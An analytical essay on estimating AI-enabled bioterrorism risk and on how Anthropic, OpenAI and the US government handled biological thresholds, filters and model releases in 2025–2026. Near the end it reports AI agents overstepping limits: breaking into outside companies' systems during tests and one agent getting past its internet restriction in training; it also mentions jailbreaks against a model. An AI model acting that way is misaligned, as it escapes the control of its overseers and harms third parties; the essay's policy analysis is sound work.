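Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, built a model of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, without direction from a state or terrorist organization, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Because the model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, he suggests reading his results as a lower bound on the total biological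 risk from AI.

He compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two tests. In a laboratory trial, it has enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It has also helped people write attack plans that a panel of specialists considers satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates for three groups of people who could afford the equipment, before any new safeguards.

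| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people, now | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

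(Another of Righetti's tables has 33 percent instead of 26. Both tables label that row as the share who would be caught, but his formula uses it as a success rate.)

In both cases, Righetti also estimates that an attack has a 20 percent chance of starting an epidemic, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 40 percent, and that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

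Multiplying the first group's present-day figures gives about 20,000 capable PhDs and 0.006 attacks a year. Adding the other groups brings the total to about 0.008 attacks a year, or one every 120 years. A fifth of these would start an epidemic, for an annual probability of 0.16 percent. The same calculation with AI gives 1.1 percent. Righetti also drew many random values from each factor's range, and the medians are almost the same: 0.15 percent now (0.02 to 1.4) and about 1 percent with AI (0.15 to 13). With AI, expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Much of the uncertainty concerns factors that are the same in both cases, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean AI might make no difference.

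AI also changes who poses most of the risk. On Righetti's central estimates, PhDs account for about three quarters of the present risk, but with AI, graduates without a biology PhD account for about 60 percent of it. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because the newly capable people are less likely to try.

Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that the share of capable graduates and others who would attempt an attack doubles, because an easier method attracts more people. No laboratory trial can test this assumption. If that share stayed the same, the annual probability would rise to about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1. His results also show that the effects of ability and willingness depend on each other. Raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent alone leaves expected deaths below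 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one in a million alone leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes pushes the figure above 100,000.

Most potential attackers would also give up early. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey that only about a third of those who put in a month's work would continue for three months, and 8 percent for a year. An AI model that helped only the most persistent would therefore add few expected deaths. Righetti puts expected deaths much higher, at 52,000 a year, if the model also helped people find new viruses, mostly because he assumes that an epidemic would then kill four times as many people.

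Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median probabilities were 0.1 percent now and 0.6 percent with AI. They had read a draft with Righetti's figures before answering, which makes their agreement with those figures weaker evidence. Some reviewers' ranges for the same factor also didn't overlap. The specialists' median for expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000, a much smaller effect than Righetti found.

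### Walsh's model and its test scores

An earlier model shows the danger of using test scores as probabilities. Walsh's *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides an attack into five steps, from the idea to delivery. Walsh used grades from OpenAI's planning exercise with GPT-4, in which specialists marked answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, as the chance of success at each step. He assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, which gave 500 expected deaths for an attacker with only the internet and 1,700 for one who also had a chatbot.

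These are deaths per attempt, not per year, since Walsh didn't estimate how many people would try. A single missing step can ruin a plan, so a plan graded 7 out of 10 doesn't have a 70 percent chance of working. Multiplying across five steps also magnifies small differences. An average advantage of 28 percent per step more than triples the final estimate, although OpenAI had found no statistically significant advantage in its exercise.

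Walsh presents the scenarios as theoretical, and his discussion of them is more useful than the totals. He points out that probability and harm are related. A more severe agent may be harder to obtain, and if someone released it, the unusual illness could prompt a faster public health response that limits deaths. Righetti's formula leaves out this relationship because it multiplies probability and harm as separate factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models cyberattacks with a Bayesian network, in which the probability of one event can depend on another. A similar model could work for biology, but someone would have to estimate how the steps affect each other as well as how likely each one is.

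### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

Researchers can ask people for the final probability instead of building a model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes its 2025 study, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The study also asked how their answers would change if AI reached various abilities by early 2026.

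| What the experts had to assume | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were a package in which developers would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median forecasts imply that the package would remove almost 90 percent of the increase, but they don't show which measure would contribute most to that reduction. They are also of little use for estimating the risk if some developers publish the weights of comparable models.

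OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best virology team by April 2025, which most participants had not expected before 2030. A later survey suggests that this did not raise the experts' estimate to 1.5 percent. After o3 had reached that level, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with the 2025 laboratory trial. Their median for a similar outcome in 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The samples were different, and some participants may not have known about o3's result, but the median would probably have been higher if people thought the test score alone made an epidemic five times as likely. The experts in the first study may have imagined that an AI able to match top virologists so soon would have many other dangerous abilities.

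The new group then learned that AI had helped beginners in the trial much less than they had predicted. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also considered hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If half of the AI group completed the core tasks, their median probability of an outbreak would be 1.3 percent. But they expected only 7 percent of that group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

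None of these forecasts covers AI-assisted attacks alone. "Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which could account for much of the 0.3 percent. The higher of the two estimates in the gain-of-function dispute implies 0.1 to 1 percent a year for accidents at just ten laboratories. The baseline is therefore not directly comparable with Righetti's 0.15 percent, although the two look similar.

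### Experts compared with superforecasters

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts were much more worried about engineered pathogens than superforecasters were. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the forecasts into the annual chance that such a pathogen kills more than 1 percent of humanity. For the years up to 2030, the figure is 0.04 percent for superforecasters and 0.18 percent for experts. For 2030 to 2050, the figures are 0.06 percent and 0.35 percent.

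The gap between the two groups largely disappeared in the 2025 study. That study was about a much smaller epidemic, so the groups may agree about moderate disasters but still disagree about extreme ones. It also involved different experts.

The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check forecasts against a result. Superforecasters' median predictions were that 8 percent of the internet group and 16 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists predicted 30 and 40 percent. In the trial, fewer than 7 percent of either group completed them. People who know a technique well may forget how hard it was to learn, which would explain why the virologists' predictions were least accurate. But the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and predicting the result of one trial is very different from predicting a pandemic.

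The 15 people who forecast the trial's results most accurately, ten of them superforecasters, put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18 percent beforehand and 0.10 percent afterward. This is a mild reason to prefer the lower estimates, but caution is warranted because participants in the 2025 study, including the superforecasters, expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did. Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI models' knowledge and overestimated how much it helps beginners.

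### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the annual probability of an attack that causes an epidemic is 0.2 percent without AI, and the epidemic would kill one million people. Expected deaths are 0.002 × 1,000,000, or 2,000 a year. If AI triples the probability, they rise to 6,000. Safeguards that remove 80 percent of the increase prevent 3,200 of the 4,000 additional deaths, leaving a total of 2,800 a year. The table changes one assumption at a time. Its low and high values for the baseline probability and the harm come from Righetti's ranges.

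| Assumption changed | Deaths a year without AI | With AI, no safeguards | With AI and safeguards | Prevented by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| AI multiplies the probability by 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5,600 | 14,400 |
| Safeguards remove only 40% of the increase | 2,000 | 6,000 | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| Baseline probability is 0.02% | 200 | 600 | 280 | 320 |
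| Baseline probability is 1.4% | 14,000 | 42,000 | 19,600 | 22,400 |
| An epidemic kills 100,000 | 200 | 600 | 280 | 320 |
| An epidemic kills 10 million | 20,000 | 60,000 | 28,000 | 32,000 |

Raising the multiplier from 3 to 10 makes the safeguards 4.5 times as valuable. The baseline probability and the harm matter more because they are much less certain. Across Righetti's ranges, the baseline changes every figure by a factor of 70 and the harm changes it by a factor of 100. Model tests and laboratory trials provide evidence about the multiplier but almost none about the baseline probability or the harm.

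The uncertainty is large enough to reverse a decision about the safeguards. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. If the safeguards cost society $5 billion a year (another invented figure), they are worth the money in the starting case, where they prevent about $27 billion of harm. They aren't worth it with either the lowest baseline or the lowest harm, because they then prevent less than $3 billion.

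### Objections to putting numbers on an attack

Nobody has ever caused an epidemic in the way these models describe. Fifty years without such an event would rule out an annual probability much above 6 percent, but wouldn't distinguish 2 percent from 0.02 percent. Waiting for more data won't help much. A forecast of 0.3 percent for 2028 implies a 99.7 percent chance of a year without one, and a forecast of 1.5 percent implies a 98.5 percent chance, so a year without one would be little reason to prefer either forecast. Other industries use numerical limits with more confidence because they have better data. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such a rate by testing parts and studying millions of flights.

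Attackers also respond to defenses, unlike faulty parts in a machine. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, whom Righetti cites, argue that methods designed for engineered systems can mislead when applied to terrorists, who look for information before they choose a target and a method. In the worked example, safeguards on one company's model might block 80 percent of the additional attacks at first. If half of the people they blocked then succeeded with an unprotected model, the real reduction would be 40 percent. An estimate that treats the 80 percent as a fixed property of the safeguards will be too optimistic. An analyst could try to model how attackers switch, but this adds another guess about people whom nobody has observed.

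Some of the evidence is secret. Righetti rates the public evidence on how many people would attempt an attack as poor and notes that national security agencies may have better data. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*, the organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament didn't ask participants to explain in writing their forecasts about catastrophic pathogens, because a good explanation might help an attacker. That was probably wise, but it means nobody can examine why experts and superforecasters disagreed. The public has to trust the forecasts without seeing the reasoning, which makes the complaint about rule by experts harder to answer.

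Precise-looking figures can also obscure wide disagreement. In the survey connected with the laboratory trial, the median forecast before forecasters saw the results was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. Estimates can vary even when they come from a single model. The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the increase as 0.1 to 0.6 percent, while the report itself gives 0.15 to 1.0 percent.

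Koessler and colleagues add that limits based on risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A company using Righetti's model could report 0.7 percent instead of 1.1 by assuming that AI wouldn't make anyone more willing to attack, and there would be no evidence to prove it wrong.

Finally, the most extreme outcomes can dominate an average. Suppose 99 percent of epidemics started by attackers would kill 100,000 people and 1 percent would kill 100 million. The average is about 1.1 million deaths, close to the figure in the worked example, and 91 percent of it comes from the rarest case. If that case is ten times rarer, the average falls to 200,000, but no available evidence could show which frequency is right. Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths a year is a median, which is less sensitive to extreme cases. If his simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, in which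 a few huge values pull up the average, their mean is nearly 60,000. A government that relies on the mean will plan largely for the worst case, much as it would under precautionary risk.

### What explicit estimates are good for

Defenders of quantification can accept most of this but reply that thresholds contain the same guesses in a form nobody can inspect. Righetti states those guesses as numbers in his model. Critics who think he is wrong about willingness can change that number in the online version and see how much the estimate changes. Without the model, few people would notice how much of the increase depends on willingness.

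This reply gives a strong reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. A threshold can also be reasonable without an estimate if the safeguards are cheap and the possible harm is enormous. Koessler and colleagues are roughly right that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them.

Estimates are also more dependable for some questions than for others. A government needs the absolute number of deaths, the least certain result, to decide whether biological misuse deserves more money than natural pandemics or road safety. It often doesn't need that number to choose between two safeguards against the same danger. Suppose one program removes 80 percent of the increase from AI, as before, and another prepares hospitals so well that any epidemic kills half as many people. If AI triples the probability, the first program leaves 2,800 expected deaths and the second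 leaves 3,000. If AI raises the probability by half, the first leaves 2,200 and the second leaves 1,500. The second program is better whenever AI multiplies the probability by less than about 2.7, regardless of the baseline and the harm, which affect both programs equally. Better laboratory trials would be especially useful for this kind of choice, because the multiplier is the one unknown they can help to measure.

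Estimates could also help a company decide when to relax a safeguard. The company could publish an estimate with each safeguard, such as a filter, and say in advance how far the estimate would have to fall before it removed the safeguard. Righetti thinks that if AI passes his two tests, the danger would justify targeted safeguards "but not overreaction", and compares them to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. He could hardly defend that judgment about proportion without some estimate of how large the danger is.

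## What companies and governments did when models reached biological thresholds

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to decide whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and have often said they couldn't tell. In every case in the table, the company released the model with safeguards, although it offered some versions only to vetted customers. "Lower" refers to Anthropic's biological threshold for known weapons (CB-1), and "higher" to its threshold for novel ones (CB-2).

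| Model | Had it reached a threshold? | Biological safeguards | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Undecided | ASL-3 protections | General public |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Refusals and expert review of suspicious requests | OpenAI's customers |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as past the lower; near the higher but judged short of it | ASL-3, plus a very broad biology filter on Fable | Fable: general public. Mythos: vetted partners |
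| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Treated as past the lower; judged short of the higher | The same as for the earlier Opus 4.8 | General public |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Past the lower; judged short of the higher, "with some uncertainty" | The same filters on Fable | As for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

### Acting before the evidence was in

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required those protections if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Earlier models had only the ASL-2 protections, which included training to refuse dangerous requests and defenses against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to defend against sophisticated non-state attackers.

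Anthropic later called its use of the stricter standard for Claude Opus 4 "a precautionary decision" and explained that, as test results improved, it could no longer rule out the danger. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had only the ASL-2 protections.

Anthropic could move this early because it had begun preparing before any of its models needed the protections. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't require them, but the company thought its next models might. METR also recommends preparing protections before models need them.

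Two months later, OpenAI faced a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that can run commands on a computer and draw on a customer's files. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who couldn't say for sure that the product would help a novice but thought releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI repeated this explanation from the system card almost word for word when it classified the reasoning version of GPT-5.

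Outside reaction to the ChatGPT agent decision was mixed. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for classifying the product as High without waiting for proof, and recommended the approach to other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on the same release, faulted OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls that go with a High classification. It added that outsiders could hardly have disproved such a claim, because the standard was so vague. The two views are compatible, since OpenAI could be right to act early and still fail to protect the model from theft.

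### A close call on novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant filters lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both products explains the company's reasoning about both biological thresholds.

The lower threshold took little discussion. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had passed this threshold, but treated it as having done so. Because earlier models had done so well, the company would have needed compelling evidence to decide otherwise.

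On the higher threshold, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert on language models to design a defense against an imaginary engineered disease of rice. Three specialized in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists. Each team had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would otherwise have taken 72.5 working days on average.

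The result is striking, but the sample is very small. If specialist knowledge made no difference once everyone had the model, generalists would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). If specialists kept a modest advantage, this would happen less often but would hardly be surprising. Every team had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

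Other results supported the same conclusion. Several experts who probed the model for dangerous help said it had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. It was also better than earlier models at predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. It stayed accurate even when Anthropic gave it misleading training data, which suggested better scientific judgment.

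Anthropic's model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It tended to accept whatever plan the user had, and sometimes carried out plans even after finding flaws in them. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used it to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it didn't know whether they would work.

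Anthropic judged Fable 5 to be below the threshold but still added filters that blocked frontier biology research and passed the user's question to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The company considered the remaining danger of a catastrophe from novel weapons "low, but higher than for any previous model".

Anthropic conceded that a sophisticated and determined state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. It didn't think such states were prioritizing this, and it was still developing protections against them.

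### How Anthropic ranked its newer models

Six weeks later, Anthropic tested Opus 5 much less thoroughly. The company believed Opus 5 didn't go beyond what Mythos 5 could do, so it ran only automated tests and left out the exercises with experts. But Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests, and sometimes better. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Opus 5 scored 59 percent and Mythos 5 scored 56, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

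Anthropic still judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 in biology. It thought Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work, and cited an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested designs. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, delivering 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other.

Three runs are a weak basis for ranking two models, especially when one was unfinished. A user whose first attempt fails can also try again. The ranking mattered because Opus 5 got the same biological protections as Opus 4.8, without Fable 5's very broad filter. Opus 5 then replaced Opus 4.8 as the model that answers the biology questions Fable blocks. If Opus 5 is nearly as capable in biology as Fable, sending it those questions reduces the danger less than Anthropic intended.

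In September, Anthropic again decided that its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of the higher threshold, and kept the existing biological safeguards on Fable 5.1. In at least one area, the difference between its restricted and ordinary models had become small. A table on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that Opus 5.5, a model outside the restricted Mythos line, scored 82.6 percent on a protein-design test with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1 percent for Mythos 5.1. Designing useful proteins is much less than making a weapon, so this score doesn't put Opus 5.5 over the threshold, but it makes the safeguards on Opus models more important.

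Mythos 5.2 followed in November and scored 85.1 percent on the same test. Anthropic limited it to vetted organizations and released the same underlying model, with safeguards, to the public as Fable 5.2. The company had now kept this two-product arrangement for three versions.

### What "cannot rule out" means in practice

The companies give precautionary reasons. They name a harm they can't rule out and guard against it without saying how likely it is. A cost-benefit calculation might support the same decision. Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year in running costs and lost work, and removes 80 percent of the danger a model adds. If a model that had crossed a threshold would cause $1 billion of expected harm a year, the filter would prevent $800 million of it. It would then be worth its cost if the chance that the model had crossed was above about 6 percent (50 / 800).

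The phrase "cannot rule it out" doesn't specify a probability. To use invented figures, one company might put the chance at 40 percent and another at 1 percent, and both could honestly use the phrase. On these figures, only the first should pay for the filter. An outsider can't tell which of the two Anthropic or OpenAI resembles.

Anthropic also handled uncertainty differently at its two thresholds. It treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower one because it couldn't be sure, but decided that the model had not crossed the higher one despite being unsure there too. Under the rule it used for Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic would probably have treated the higher threshold as crossed, because a model it now describes as "near the border" of a threshold is not sufficiently far below it.

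One defense of the decision is that the higher threshold is harder to meet. It concerns whether a model can replace experts rather than just help them work faster, and Anthropic had specific reasons to think that Mythos 5 couldn't replace them. The decision also made less practical difference than it might have, because Anthropic's filter over a wider range of biology is roughly what its policy promises above the higher threshold. Another possible explanation is the burden of adding protections. Anthropic already had those for the lower threshold, so assuming that a model had crossed it added little burden. Protection against hacking by leading states, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry at the higher threshold, would be much harder to provide.

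Neither company has demanded zero risk in practice. Anthropic sells the model while calling the remaining danger from known weapons "low but still not negligible." Anthropic also doesn't have to identify a suspect to use its filters, and a person whose question triggers one usually gets an answer from a weaker model.

Precaution makes it harder to find out whether the safeguards were necessary. Anthropic says it may study a threshold in less detail if the matching protections are already in place, because the answer matters less to its overall view of the risk. This saves time for more urgent tests, but the company would need a detailed study to justify removing a protection, and it now has less reason to conduct one. After the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to beginners, Anthropic kept treating its new models as having crossed the lower threshold. That may well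 be right, since the newer models are more capable.

### The filter that Anthropic relaxed

In August 2026, Anthropic loosened a safeguard that had blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic had known that most of the people affected would be harmless. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. The broad filter let other users have the model sooner, but most of the burden fell on biologists.

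Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the filter blocks, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the filter. In the company's own tests, the new version sent about 85 percent fewer biology questions to the weaker model. The change mostly helped doctors and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

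The evidence that justified this change showed that Anthropic's filter had become better at separating harmless questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic had not concluded that the model was less dangerous than it first thought, and the same announcement warned that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. No safeguard in these cases seems to have been removed because a test showed less danger than expected.

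The announcement also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. In Corry's terms, this is language about a threat, but it accompanied an adjustment to a filter.

### What the safeguards cost biologists

Anthropic presented Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery and scientific research while sending researchers' questions to an older model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the launch quickly drew a backlash over this. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi considered Fable 5 obviously the best model available but called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

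The effect of a blocked question depends on how someone uses the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model answers and the user gets a notice. Software that other companies build on Fable 5 receives a refusal unless the developer has set up another model to take over. A laboratory could leave an automated analysis running overnight and find that it had stopped at the first question about a virus.

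Professional biologists had to wait for a separate way to get access. Anthropic said in June that it was setting up access for vetted researchers. Later that summer, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described such a program as one of the company's highest priorities, and reported results that its own staff had obtained partly with Mythos. By November, life scientists could apply for more permissive safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Vetting is likely to suit university departments and drug companies better than independent researchers or small laboratories in poor countries, who may have more trouble proving who they are and what they want the model for.

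Anthropic also monitors use of the Mythos models. By default, it keeps customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse, and thezvi reports the same condition for Fable 5. The company is developing a system that would run these checks on data stored in a customer's own infrastructure, which would help a hospital or drug company with confidential records, although automated monitoring would continue.

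Few measurements show how much useful work these safeguards prevent. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. The gap of 0.7 points comes from tasks in which the safeguards intervened. This average loss is small, but it is a poor guide to the effect on virologists, whose questions the filters are most likely to block. The 85 percent reduction in diverted questions doesn't show how much useful work the filter had prevented either, since a diversion may have set back a vaccine researcher far more than a student asking about cells. Neither figure covers research that scientists delayed or gave up.

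### Why the government suspended Fable 5

In June 2026, soon after Fable 5's launch, the US government took the most drastic government action against these models by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company cut off access for everyone.

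Biology seems to have played no part in the US shutdown of Fable 5. The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for the model. The company reviewed a demonstration in which somebody used the technique to find a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is mostly Anthropic's account, though TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* also describes a dispute over jailbreaks.

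Anthropic objected that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a model offline, no advanced model might ever be safe enough to launch. This is a good argument against a zero-risk standard but a weaker defense of this particular model, because the government may have known something it left out of the letter.

The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. TechRadar, citing Reuters, reports that the restrictions ended after stronger safeguards were in place.

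The suspension looks more like emergency politics than any of the companies' biological decisions do. Officials acted immediately, for undisclosed national security reasons, and gave users no chance to argue. But export controls are an established legal tool, so it is hard to name a rule that the government broke. The order covered both models in full, so it briefly cut off their biological abilities as well. There seems to have been no separate government restriction on what AI models may do in biology.

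### Why companies paused other work

In 2026, companies paused training over dangers other than biological misuse. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until late August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It paused more training in September after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into the systems of three outside organizations during badly configured tests.

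This pattern suggests that companies stop more readily in response to incidents than to test scores. Similarly, the 2014 pause in virology funding came shortly after laboratory accidents. An incident is harder to explain away than a score, because nobody has to argue about whether a model could break into another company's systems after it has done so.

Several decisions don't fit this pattern, however. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in the company's own tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In April, Anthropic had decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because its abilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. No incident preceded Anthropic's decision in November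 to postpone training its next model.

The kind of danger may explain companies' responses better than the kind of evidence does. An agent that escapes its restrictions can do damage while the company is still training or testing it, so the company has to stop that work. Biological misuse requires a person who wants to cause harm and has access to the model, so the company can block that person's questions or limit access while it continues training. Anthropic, for example, blocked scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons and kept its models on sale.

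A serious biological incident involving AI might well lead to a pause or harsher measures. The companies have not faced one, so their restraint in biology could reflect a considered view of how to handle misuse or simply the lack of an emergency.

### Who checks the companies' judgments

Outside organizations contribute a good deal to the biological evidence before Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. For Mythos 5, the consulting firm Deloitte tested the model for dangerous biological help, SecureBio helped write the virology tests, and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, graded the design tasks. But Anthropic decided what the combined results meant, including how much weight to give the rice exercise.

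Governments have had a smaller role in biological assessments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, but the system card describes only its work on cyberattacks and the model's own behavior. Neither the institute nor the American center that has helped with biological red teaming decides whether a model has crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds.

In an outside review, MCNAIR criticized the evidence behind the September decision on Mythos 5.1 as too subjective. The finding depended heavily on exercises in which people rated the model's help, and Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of the chemical and biological danger. Subjective ratings are hard to avoid when the threshold is whether a model can replace human expertise, because no automated test measures that directly. A third-party assessment is more valuable in such cases, since other experts could reasonably weigh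 the same ratings differently.

Some of the evidence is also secret. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. The company removed information that could help attackers, proprietary information, and analyses it was still refining. There is good reason to withhold information that could help attackers, but withholding proprietary information protects Anthropic's business as much as the public. Outside evaluators could read the full version under a confidentiality agreement and report whether they accept its conclusions, which would address both concerns without publishing the details.

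The public also learns some details only after a model is released. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it promised to discuss the remaining danger from novel weapons more fully in a forthcoming Risk Report, so anyone who wanted to challenge that part of the argument would have had to do so after the model was already on sale.
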